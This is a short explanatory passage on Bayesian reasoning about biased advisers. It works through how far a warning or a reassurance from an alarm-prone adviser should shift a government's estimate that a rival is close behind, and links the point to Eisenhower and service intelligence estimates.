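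Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is close behind. An adviser who gains from alarm would warn of a close rival 90% of the time if there was one and 60% of the time if there wasn't. A warning from this adviser should raise the government's estimate only to 60%. A neutral adviser would also warn 90% of the time if there was a close rival, but only 10% of the time if there wasn't, so a warning from them should raise the estimate to 90%.

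Reassurance from the alarmist adviser is more informative than a warning. If that adviser says that the rival is not close, the chance that it is close falls from 50% to 20%. By the same reasoning, Eisenhower would have learned more from an Air Force estimate below the Army's than from either service's usual dissent.
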